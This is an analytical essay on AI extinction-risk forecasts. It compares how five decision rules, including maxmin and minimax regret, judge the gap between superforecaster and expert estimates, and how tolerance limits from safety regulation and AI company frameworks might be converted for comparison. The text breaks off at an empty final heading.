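# Comparing decision rules on the gap between superforecaster and expert estimates of AI extinction risk

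## The disagreement over AI extinction risk and the five decision rules

In 2022 the organisers of a forecasting tournament asked two groups how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction by 2100, defining extinction as fewer than 5,000 humans left alive. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts on questions that mostly resolve within a few years, gave a median answer of 0.38%. Experts in AI gave a median of 3%, about eight times as high. A government willing to accept at most a 1% chance of extinction over that period would therefore find the risk from advanced AI acceptable if it used the superforecasters' median, but not if it used the experts'.

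Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers several rules for a case like this, including expected utility, maxmin, alpha-maxmin, minimax regret and interval dominance. People who agree on every number can still reach different verdicts if they use different rules, so whether AI passes a limit may depend on the rule as well as the forecasts. Applying all five rules to the same numbers shows how much the verdict depends on the rule and how much on the forecasts.

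### The two groups and the limit

Hadshar, writing with the tournament's organisers, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts from several fields. Both groups have some claim to be believed, since the superforecasters have a measured record, though mostly on short-range questions, and the experts know the subject. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group's views changed materially after four months of discussion with incentives for sharing the best arguments.

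One could instead wait and see who forecasts better. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved and found the two groups almost equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, while experts had given 24.6%. This is only a weak reason to lean towards the experts on AI, because short-run accuracy across the whole tournament showed almost no correlation with people's views on long-run risks.

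The split has also appeared since 2022. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts' median scores for expected harm clustered around "substantial", but they disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. They disagreed more about dangers such as misalignment, which have no historical frequencies to base an estimate on, than about cybercrime, which has them.

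A tolerance limit is the highest probability of extinction that a rule-maker will accept over a stated period. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly asks AI companies to state the maximum risk they will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. It criticises one company for promising only to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level. No forecast could exceed a limit worded like that, because the limit has no number or date, unlike "at most 1% by 2100".

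The timing of the limit also matters, because an organisation that sets its limit after estimating the risk can fit the limit to the estimate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the usual sequence in risk management, in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyses the risks.

### Risk, ambiguity and ranges

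"Extinction risk" ordinarily means the danger of extinction, but decision theorists often use "risk" more narrowly, for uncertainty with known probabilities, and say "ambiguity" when the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the difference with an urn of ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet on red is risky because its chance of winning is known to be one in three, while a bet on blue is ambiguous because its chance could be anything from zero to two in three.

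Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of them would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". Both times they choose the bet with known odds. Daniel Ellsberg described this pattern in 1961. No single set of probabilities can account for it, because preferring red to blue implies that red is more likely, while preferring "not red" to "not blue" implies that blue is. Anyone who holds that a rational person always acts on one exact probability must therefore call these choices irrational. Others consider them a sensible response to missing information. Another explanation is that people suspect whoever offers the bet of having rigged the urn.

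AI extinction, like the blue marbles, has no known probability, because there are no past cases to count. Some of the people who offer numbers say so themselves. The Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, as saying that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

A decision-maker facing ambiguity can work with a probability range, formally called a credal set, and treat every value between its lower and upper ends as admissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee in which each member holds one exact probability. Unless all the members favour the same option, the decision-maker needs a further rule to choose. A range of 0.38% to 3% differs from a best guess of 1.7% with a margin of error because it does not imply that the middle is likelier than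 the ends.

If someone picks one number arbitrarily from a range of probabilities, the decision based on it can be arbitrary too. Troffaes (2007), *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, gives an example in which a coin has an unknown probability of landing heads, between 28% and 70%, and a player chooses among six bets. If the probability is below 40%, the best bet pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads. Between 40% and about 67%, the best bet pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Above that, the best bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails.

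### Five rules and one bridge

A town council has to decide whether to keep an old bridge open for the next ten years. Its two engineers put the chance of collapse at 2% and 9%. Keeping the bridge open saves the town journeys worth 6 million, and a collapse would cost 100 million with all harms counted. At 2%, the expected loss is 2 million, so keeping the bridge open leaves the town 4 million ahead. At 9%, the expected loss is 9 million, so the town ends up 3 million behind.

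| Option | Value if the chance is 2% | Value if the chance is 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the bridge open | +4 million | −3 million |
| Close it | 0 | 0 |

Under **expected utility**, the council settles on one probability and chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted value. If it averages the engineers' figures, it gets 5.5%. At that probability, an open bridge has an expected value of half a million, so the council keeps it open. If the council uses only the more pessimistic engineer's figure, it closes the bridge.

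Under **maxmin**, the council finds each option's lowest expected value across the range and picks the option for which that value is highest. The lowest value is −3 million for opening the bridge and 0 for closing it, so the council closes it. This rule is less cautious than one based on the worst event, because expected value weights a collapse by its probability. A council that considered only the collapse itself would never open any bridge.

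Under **alpha-maxmin**, the council scores each option by a weighted mix of its worst and best expected values, with alpha as the weight on the worst. At an alpha of 0.5, keeping the bridge open scores +0.5 million, so the council does so. At 0.7, it scores −0.9 million, so the council closes the bridge. Engineers can't supply alpha because it expresses how cautious the council wants to be.

Under **minimax regret**, the council works out how far each option falls short of the best one at each probability in the range, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Keeping the bridge open falls short by at most 3 million, when the chance is 9%, and closing it by at most 4 million, when the chance is 2%, so the council keeps it open.

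**Interval dominance.** The council discards an option only if its best expected value is below another option's worst. Keeping the bridge open has an expected value between −3 and +4 million, and closing it has a value of 0, so the council can discard neither and the rule doesn't settle the choice. If a repair would leave the town at least 1 million ahead on either engineer's figure, the council would discard closing the bridge but not keeping it open unrepaired.

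Maxmin and minimax regret are easy to confuse because both guard against a bad case. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, notes that they give the same choice only in special cases. Maxmin compares options by their worst outcomes, while minimax regret compares them by how far each could fall short of the alternative, so it counts forgone benefits as a loss. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers models that combine the climate and the economy, describes regret as the less conservative of the two, and the bridge example fits that description. But minimax regret can also favor caution. If the more pessimistic engineer had said 12%, keeping the bridge open could have left the town 6 million worse off than closing it, and minimax regret would have closed it as well.

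The coin example has the same kind of split. One of the six bets is safe and pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. Maxmin selects it, although it is not the best bet at any probability in the range. Interval dominance removes one bet and leaves the player to choose among the other five.

Troffaes concludes that the right rule depends on what the decision-maker wants from a choice, and Manski argues that when no option is at least as good as the others in every possible state of the world, a choice can be called reasonable but not optimal. Analysts in other fields have responded by using several criteria side by side. *How robust is a robust policy* applies five measures of robustness to European energy policy and recommends using more than one, because each captures a different aspect of a policy. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) sets out when such measures agree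 and disagree, and tests its framework on case studies from Australia, Italy and the Netherlands.

Applying five rules gives an analyst five chances to find the answer they wanted. The best protection against this is to fix the inputs before applying any rule.

### The order of the work

1. *Build the range.* The base range is 0.38% to 3%, the two medians from 2022. Because its ends are medians, some individual forecasters fall outside it on both sides.
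2. *Put the limits on the same scale.* An annual limit and a probability by 2100 cannot be compared directly. A chance of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to 0.78% over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, and that is one of three test limits. The others, 1.9% and 4.9%, are break-even risks from the economist Charles Jones, meaning extinction probabilities at which the expected benefits of going ahead exactly offset the expected loss.
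3. *Value the options.* "Proceed" brings the benefits and the extinction risk of advanced AI. "Hold" brings neither.
4. *Apply each rule* to the same range, limits and values.
5. *Vary the inputs* one at a time and record where the verdict changes.

The second step already narrows the dispute. A limit of 4.9% is above both medians, so someone who adopts it doesn't need to resolve the disagreement. Limits of 0.78% and 1.9% fall between the medians, so the choice of rule can matter under those limits.

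A technical reason to set the range first and then leave it unchanged is that, under maxmin, its width can reflect caution as well as knowledge. Hill (2018) explains in *Decision under Uncertainty* that if two people using maxmin value outcomes alike, the one more averse to uncertainty has the wider set of probabilities. Their choices alone do not show whether a range is wide because of caution or limited knowledge. An analyst who lowers the top of the range after an option fails under maxmin therefore makes the decision less cautious, even though the change looks like a correction to the evidence.

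Hill sees a threat here to the usual division of labour in public decisions, in which experts supply the facts and society supplies the values. Manski is more optimistic and thinks researchers can specify what might be true while society specifies what it cares about. Taking both ends of the range from a published tournament helps to keep the two jobs apart, but not completely, since somebody still chose those two medians over other estimates.

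Someone judging a comparison made by another analyst can start from three questions that Manski puts to any comparison of policies: what counts as welfare, which actions are feasible, and what is known about their consequences. For AI extinction risk, the answers should include:

- the outcome and the period, identical for the probabilities and the limits. Axios points out that some people use "doom" for literal extinction and others for the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, and estimates of such different things do not belong in one range;
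- whose estimate sets each end of the range, and whether it is a median, an average or one person's view;
- the options compared, including any between proceeding and holding, and the value placed on each, with extinction valued openly;
- the settings inside the rules, which are the weights used to average the groups' estimates under expected utility and the size of alpha under alpha-maxmin;
- the verdict of every rule the analyst tried, including interval dominance when it gives none;
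- the point at which each verdict flips. "Hold, under maxmin" is hard to assess alone. A reader can check "hold, unless the upper end of the range falls below 1.9%" against their own view of the experts.

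## Building a probability range from tournaments and surveys

Both ends of the base range come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Hadshar's post lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but a table in it shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so the two counts must be swapped. Many of the experts specialised in nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and only 29 AI experts gave a figure for extinction. Their median answer, 3%, is the upper end of the range.

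### How the tournament worked

Before 2022, there were few estimates of the probability of human extinction beyond individual guesses, such as those in the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, recalls in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the team spent about six months on definitions. Earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from public annoyance to human extinction.

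The forecasting had four stages. Participants first gave their own forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw what other teams had said and could revise again. Teammates voted on whose comments had helped most, and the organisers paid cash prizes to the winners.

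Paying people for accuracy is harder when the question concerns 2100. The organisers instead used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer, and earned more the closer they came. Someone who expects other careful people to aim at the truth should do well by aiming at it too. Karger and co-authors had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions whose answers would soon be known. They paid one group for accuracy, paid another for predicting superforecasters' answers, and gave a third no reward for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third.

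These rewards covered only predictions about other people. Hadshar lists incentives among the tournament's advantages over ordinary surveys, but Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the organisers' report mainly uses participants' own long-run beliefs, which were not rewarded.

The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts were also less worried. Among the top fifth, Hadshar gives a median probability of AI extinction by 2100 of 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts. If people who predict their peers well also predict the world well, the whole range should be much lower. But the expert figure comes from five people, and the superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

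Four months of argument changed participants' forecasts little. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is easier when nobody will check the answer for decades. The medians did move somewhat on AI. Superforecasters gave 0.5% in the first stage, while the experts' median fell from 6% in that stage to 3% by the end. Karger doubts that persuasion explains all of this, since public attention to AI safety was also changing at the time. Many experts also left early, and a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* puts the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If the experts who left were more worried than those who stayed, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

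### The medians at three dates

The organisers asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100.

| By the end of | Superforecasters (88) | AI experts (29) | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.07 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 2.62 |

The ratio between the two groups' estimates shrinks over time, while the difference grows. The ratio matters most to someone who multiplies each probability by the size of the loss, because a probability eight times as high gives an expected loss eight times as high. Someone with a fixed limit on acceptable risk cares more about whether each estimate is above or below that limit.

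The groups also appear to disagree partly about timing. Dividing each group's 2050 figure in the table by its 2100 figure implies that superforecasters placed about 8% of the century's risk before 2050 and experts about 37%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a follow-up in April and May 2023, in which 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI discussed their differences for eight weeks. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12% and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, so most of the gap remained. Yet both groups put the chance of AI that outperforms humans in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100 at around 90%. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the sceptics' estimate was 30% and the worried group's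 was 40%.

Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also gave fairly similar dates for the arrival of advanced AI, with medians of 2046 and 2060 respectively. They disagreed much more about what would follow. Experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

According to Karger, the less worried participants were also more confident that regulation or collective action would keep people from using dangerous systems. If superforecasters reached 0.38%, the lower end of the range, partly by assuming that governments would restrict dangerous AI, a government can't cite that figure as a reason to leave such AI unrestricted.

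### What the 2025 accuracy check can show

The two groups scored almost the same overall in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 check, but their relative accuracy varied by subject. On three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, experts had given probabilities of 21% to 44% to the results AI systems later achieved, and superforecasters had given 7% to 20%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters a 2.3% chance.

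The experts did not necessarily understand technology better than the superforecasters. They also expected faster progress on climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. Superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

Neither group's record justifies much deference on its own. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. An algorithm that assumes no change would also score well on human extinction in every year before it occurred.

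Taking the median of many forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance. This is a good reason to build the range from medians, to the extent that short-run results carry over to long-run forecasts.

There is little evidence that forecasters' short-run accuracy is related to their views on long-run risk, since the correlation is near zero. Karger had predicted a muddled result because people who disagreed sharply about extinction had given similar short-run forecasts, which left little difference in accuracy to measure between them.

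In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasting scores are poor at detecting overestimates of very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, and so greatly overstates the chance of very rare events. It would take something like a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another, to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster score higher. The 2025 check used 38 questions, too few to show whether either group overstates a risk as rare as extinction might be.

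The check is relevant to timing. People who expected AI to advance slowly had less reason to fear it this century, so forecasters who learn that they underestimated its progress have some reason to raise their estimates of extinction risk. Superforecasters have more reason to do so than experts, but the check can't be used to calculate how large the increase should be.

### Setting other estimates beside the medians

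Later surveys and forecasting sites offer many more numbers, but few of them answer the tournament's question.

The nearest match comes from Metaculus, a website where users forecast public questions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) reports that as of March 2026 the site's mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. The AI portion matches the experts' median from 2022, but it is not fully independent support because Metaculus users could read the tournament's results before answering.

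The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers answers from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

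One can combine these two figures into a rough overall estimate. *Introducing LEAP* reports that experts on the panel in 2025 gave slow progress 28% and rapid progress 23%, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in the middle scenario is between 2% and 10%, the overall chance of catastrophe is about 4% to 8%. The estimate is rough because it mixes averages with medians, and because the weights come from a question about how many panellists would later choose each description, which is not quite the same as how likely each one is.

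The Institute's post gives no superforecaster median for this catastrophe question, so the panel cannot provide new endpoints for the probability range. The post does give both groups' answers for a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters were more pessimistic about this event, giving it a 70% probability compared with the experts' 62%. They evidently think AI is dangerous but doubt that the harm would reach the scale of extinction.

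| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Condition | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and AI experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humans within five years | by 2100 | none | 2.13% and 12% | Hadshar |
| Sceptics and worried group, 2023 | existential catastrophe from AI | by 2100 | none | 0.12% and 20% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | extinction or near-extinction from AI | by 2100 | none | about 3% | *The Economics of p(doom)* |
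| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humans within five years | by 2100 | slow or rapid progress | 2% or 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |

The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish AI research, and the results fit even less well. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, a page on a betting site, reproduces the wording of one question. Respondents must assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, then divide 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Extinction is only one example of an "extremely bad" outcome, the question has no end date, and the assumption excludes the possibility that the technology never arrives. The same person could therefore consistently answer 5% to this question and 3% to the tournament's.

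### Mixing outcomes

It is easy to combine estimates of different outcomes by mistake. The experts' median is 8 times the superforecasters' for extinction and between 5 and 6 times for catastrophe. Comparing the superforecasters' extinction median of 0.38% with the experts' catastrophe median of 12% would wrongly give a factor of more than 30.

The word "catastrophic" can cover harms far smaller than extinction. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises a Delphi study in which 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. A harm could count as catastrophic if it caused over $100 billion in damage or killed more than a million people. Tournament experts had estimated the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0.02%. Both groups could be right, because a $100 billion loss is much more likely than human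 extinction.

*The Economics of p(doom)* is careful work, but it makes a similar mistake when it gives Ord's estimate of one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100. Hadshar points out that Ord was estimating something broader, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2120. Ord's definition might include a permanent dictatorship, even if nobody died.

### Forecasts that assume AGI

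After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. They defined AGI roughly as AI that can cheaply replace all human labour. Under this assumption, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the 78 superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the experts who replied. For extinction by 2200, the medians under the same assumption were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts.

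Someone who gave both of the superforecasters' medians would have to put the chance of AGI by 2070 at no more than 22.5%, because 1% multiplied by that chance can't exceed 0.225%. That is hard to reconcile with the superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system, which was 2060. The organisers defined the two technologies differently, and the median on each question may come from a different person, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But the mismatch is large, and it suggests that the superforecasters' low figure depends heavily on what they took AGI to mean.

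There is a good argument for using the conditional figures when choosing between proceeding and holding. Proceeding means building advanced AI, and a forecast that also averages over futures in which nobody manages to build it will understate the risk of doing so. This argument has become stronger since 2022, because AI has advanced faster than either group expected and a future without AGI by 2070 now looks less likely.

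That argument would give a range of 1% to 6%, which is the strongest alternative to the base range but has weaker evidence behind it. Only 23 experts answered, and the follow-up question was about "human extinction" with no further detail, whereas the tournament specified extinction caused by AI and set a threshold of 5,000 survivors.

### Differences inside each group

A median doesn't show how much a group's members disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor give the quartiles, which bound the middle half of the answers. For AI experts, the quartiles were 0.25% and 12%. For superforecasters, the upper quartile was 1%, and the lower was too close to zero to read off the chart.

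At least a quarter of the AI experts thought extinction less likely than the median superforecaster did, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it at 1% or more. Group membership is therefore a weaker guide to a person's estimate than one would expect from the two medians. The middle half of the experts' estimates alone spans a factor of 48, six times the factor spanned by the base range.

### Wording and recruitment

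The organisers also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose medians were 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both numbers fall between the comparable answers of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then asked the same people again, after showing them a list of eight to ten unlikely events with known probabilities. The median for AI fell to 1 in 30 million and the median for all causes fell to 1 in 15 million, each a drop by a factor of more than half a million.

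One explanation is that people have little feel for small probabilities and say "2%" when they mean "hardly ever". During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. Rodriguez then heard, for comparison, that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, and raised the guess to 1 in 70,000, closer to the correct answer of about 1 in 50,000.

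But the list may also have misled people. When the organisers removed the lowest probabilities from it, several respondents picked whatever was now lowest. Perhaps they wanted to say that the risk was tiny and chose the nearest number available.

Nobody had tested superforecasters or experts in this way when Karger described the results. An Institute employee, commenting on the tournament's announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among them because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely. Another commenter correctly replied that an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still matter a great deal. A drop of that size would take both ends of the range far below any limit under discussion.

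Recruitment could have biased the estimates in either direction. About 500 people applied as experts, and Karger calls those who took part a convenience sample, meaning people who happened to be available and willing. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of superforecasters. That would tend to raise the experts' median. Karger adds that the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to spend months forecasting them, which would lower the median. Three superforecasters declined to join because they thought the risks too small to be worth their time, so those who did take part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

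Who counts as an AI expert matters too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them. A survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish these explanations, so it can't show whether recruiting more safety specialists adds knowledge or bias.

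### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these probabilities at all. They argue that forecasters cannot justify their numbers by counting past cases, as car insurers do, because no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Forecasters also have no theory of technological progress and politics comparable to the physics that astronomers combine with a record of thousands of small impacts to estimate the danger from large asteroids. That leaves forecasters with their own judgement, and the reasons that tournament participants wrote down seem to Narayanan and Kapoor like the same speculation that anyone might offer. They argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, and that a hunch does not provide one. They do not object to forecasting as research or as an aid to private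 decisions.

Some of the tournament's results support them. For extinction from causes beyond human control, such as asteroids, the experts and the superforecasters had a physical record to work from and gave nearly identical answers of about 0.004%. They had no such record for AI, and their answers differed by a factor of eight.

A defender of ranges can reply that a person who offers 0.38% to 3% commits to much less than a person who offers 1.7%. If the decision is the same at both ends of the range, nobody has to settle which group to trust. Karger recommends using the forecasts this way, and Matt Clancy's cost-benefit study *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives an example. Clancy ran the analysis with each group's forecasts and found that the results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used, which is useful to know even if both groups are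 wrong.

Using a range addresses the complaint about false precision but not the complaint about bias, because the ends of the range are also guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters overstate the risk from AI, partly because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to enter the field. If they are right, both ends may be too high, and the true value may lie below the range. Karger, who is far more sympathetic to forecasting, similarly warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates. An analyst could widen the range to cover every such worry, from 1 in 30 million to 20%, but the verdict would then depend almost entirely on how cautious the decision-maker is.

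A government that ignores all such numbers still has to allow advanced AI or restrict it, and either choice assumes something about how dangerous AI is. Using the numbers can at least make that assumption explicit. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still object to a minister who announces that the risk is 3% and regulates on that basis. The base range can support a more modest statement, such as "anyone who accepts these two ends and uses maxmin should hold". Someone who rejects the ends can reject this conclusion without disputing the reasoning.

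### From two groups to one decision-maker

The base range shows how far people disagree with each other, but the decision rules require a single decision-maker's range. A minister who has no view of her own, finds both groups credible and can't tell which is right might reasonably use their two medians as the ends of her range. But her range might justifiably differ from theirs for several reasons.

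Each forecaster is also uncertain, and a spread of best guesses doesn't include that uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from the uncertainty each expert expressed. Many of the panel's questions concerned measurable quantities such as electricity use, so the same split may not hold for the probability of a single event. Still, the finding suggests that a range based on disagreement alone will often be too narrow.

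Disagreement can also make a range too wide, since the width depends on whose estimates are included. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* cites one AI researcher, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, and another, Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. A range that includes every prominent view therefore covers nearly every probability. The minister needs a standard for deciding which estimates to include, and that standard can't come from the forecasts themselves.

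Part of the disagreement may reflect different views of how fragile the world is in general, rather than different views of AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and pandemics. A minister who already has a firm view on the world's fragility could reasonably lean towards one end of the range.

These are the main ranges that one could build from the same body of evidence:

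| Range | What the two ends are | Main weakness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% to 3% (base) | final medians for AI extinction by 2100 | medians hide the spread within groups | Hadshar |
| 0.5% to 6% | the same question, before any discussion | less thought behind the answers | Rodriguez and Harris |
| 0.088% to 0.24% | medians of the best reciprocal scorers | only five experts | Hadshar |
| 1% to 6% | medians for extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | looser wording, fewer experts | Hadshar |
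| 0.25% to 12% | quartiles of the AI experts | leaves out superforecasters | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| 0.12% to 20% | final medians of the 2023 groups | broader outcome, groups chosen because they disagreed | Forecasting Research Institute |

The base range is the best starting point because its two ends differ only in which group gave the estimate. Both groups considered the same outcome, with the same definition and end date, after the same four stages of discussion. Every other option changes the question or relies on fewer people, except the first-stage medians, which participants gave before hearing the other side's arguments.

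## Converting tolerance limits to the same outcome and period

Safety regulators usually limit the chance that one person dies in one year, whereas forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance that almost everyone dies by 2100. Comparing the two requires a limit on the chance of extinction over the same 78 years. Converting the period takes simple arithmetic, but converting the outcome is harder because regulators wrote their limits for accidents that leave nearly everyone alive.

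### Limits for people near a hazard

The limits that many industries use today began with British nuclear power. After the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear stations. He wanted those levels to be based on public opinion. HSE noted in the resulting document that this use of "tolerable" was new.

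HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes three regions of risk. A risk is unacceptable above an upper boundary and broadly acceptable below a lower one. A risk between the two is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the scheme beyond the nuclear industry.

According to Risktec, a safety consultancy, hazardous industries internationally set the maximum tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. For both groups, they treat a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. HSE chose the 1 in 1,000 limit because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups already faced, so the limit was originally based on what people tolerated.

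The public's limit is the relevant one for extinction because nobody can opt out of that risk, whereas workers are paid for the risks they run and can leave their jobs.

### A limit for extinction itself

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has proposed a much lower figure. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Whitworth (2025) quotes his argument that if people accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion. Russell does not repeat "per year" for extinction in that quote, but Shortform (2025), summarising a podcast with him from the same month, gives the limit as less than 1 in 100 million annually.

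Measured by expected deaths, the proposal is lenient, because its limit on the probability of extinction is only 10 to 100 times lower than the limit for a meltdown. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, a 1 in 10 million chance of one each year would mean an average of 0.001 deaths a year. A 1 in 100 million chance each year of losing eight billion people would mean an average of 80 deaths a year.

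Russell had earlier argued for safety requirements without giving a number. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he told a US Senate forum that developers should have to show regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, as the makers of aircraft and medicines do. He conceded that "safe" was too ill-defined a requirement and suggested starting with proofs that a system will not do certain obviously unacceptable things, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers. NDTV has since quoted him urging governments to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence". That would give extinction a separate limit from financial crashes or cyberattacks.

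### What AI companies have stated

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed the safety policies of twelve companies that build advanced AI. None had stated its own limit in a usable form, with both a severity and a probability, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance.

Several companies specified a severity of harm but not the probability of it that they would accept. OpenAI, for example, counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. For misuse, xAI used a threshold of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. It set no tolerance for loss of control, the focus of Russell's research. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set risk acceptance criteria for misalignment, in which an AI system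 pursues aims its developers did not intend.

"A hundred deaths" has no probability or period attached, so nobody can convert it into a limit for 2100. The assessment also found almost no evidence that companies had sought outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept. It covers the policies as they stood in 2025, and Anthropic, which scored highest overall, replaced its policy in February 2026.

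*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in AI research and policy about 98 statements. The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that whoever sets a threshold should justify it. They reached no consensus on how to justify it. The options included expert opinion, public preferences, thresholds from other industries and cost-benefit analysis. HSE's figures come from other industries, while two of the three test limits, Jones's 1.9% and 4.9%, come from weighing benefits against losses.

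### What the public would accept

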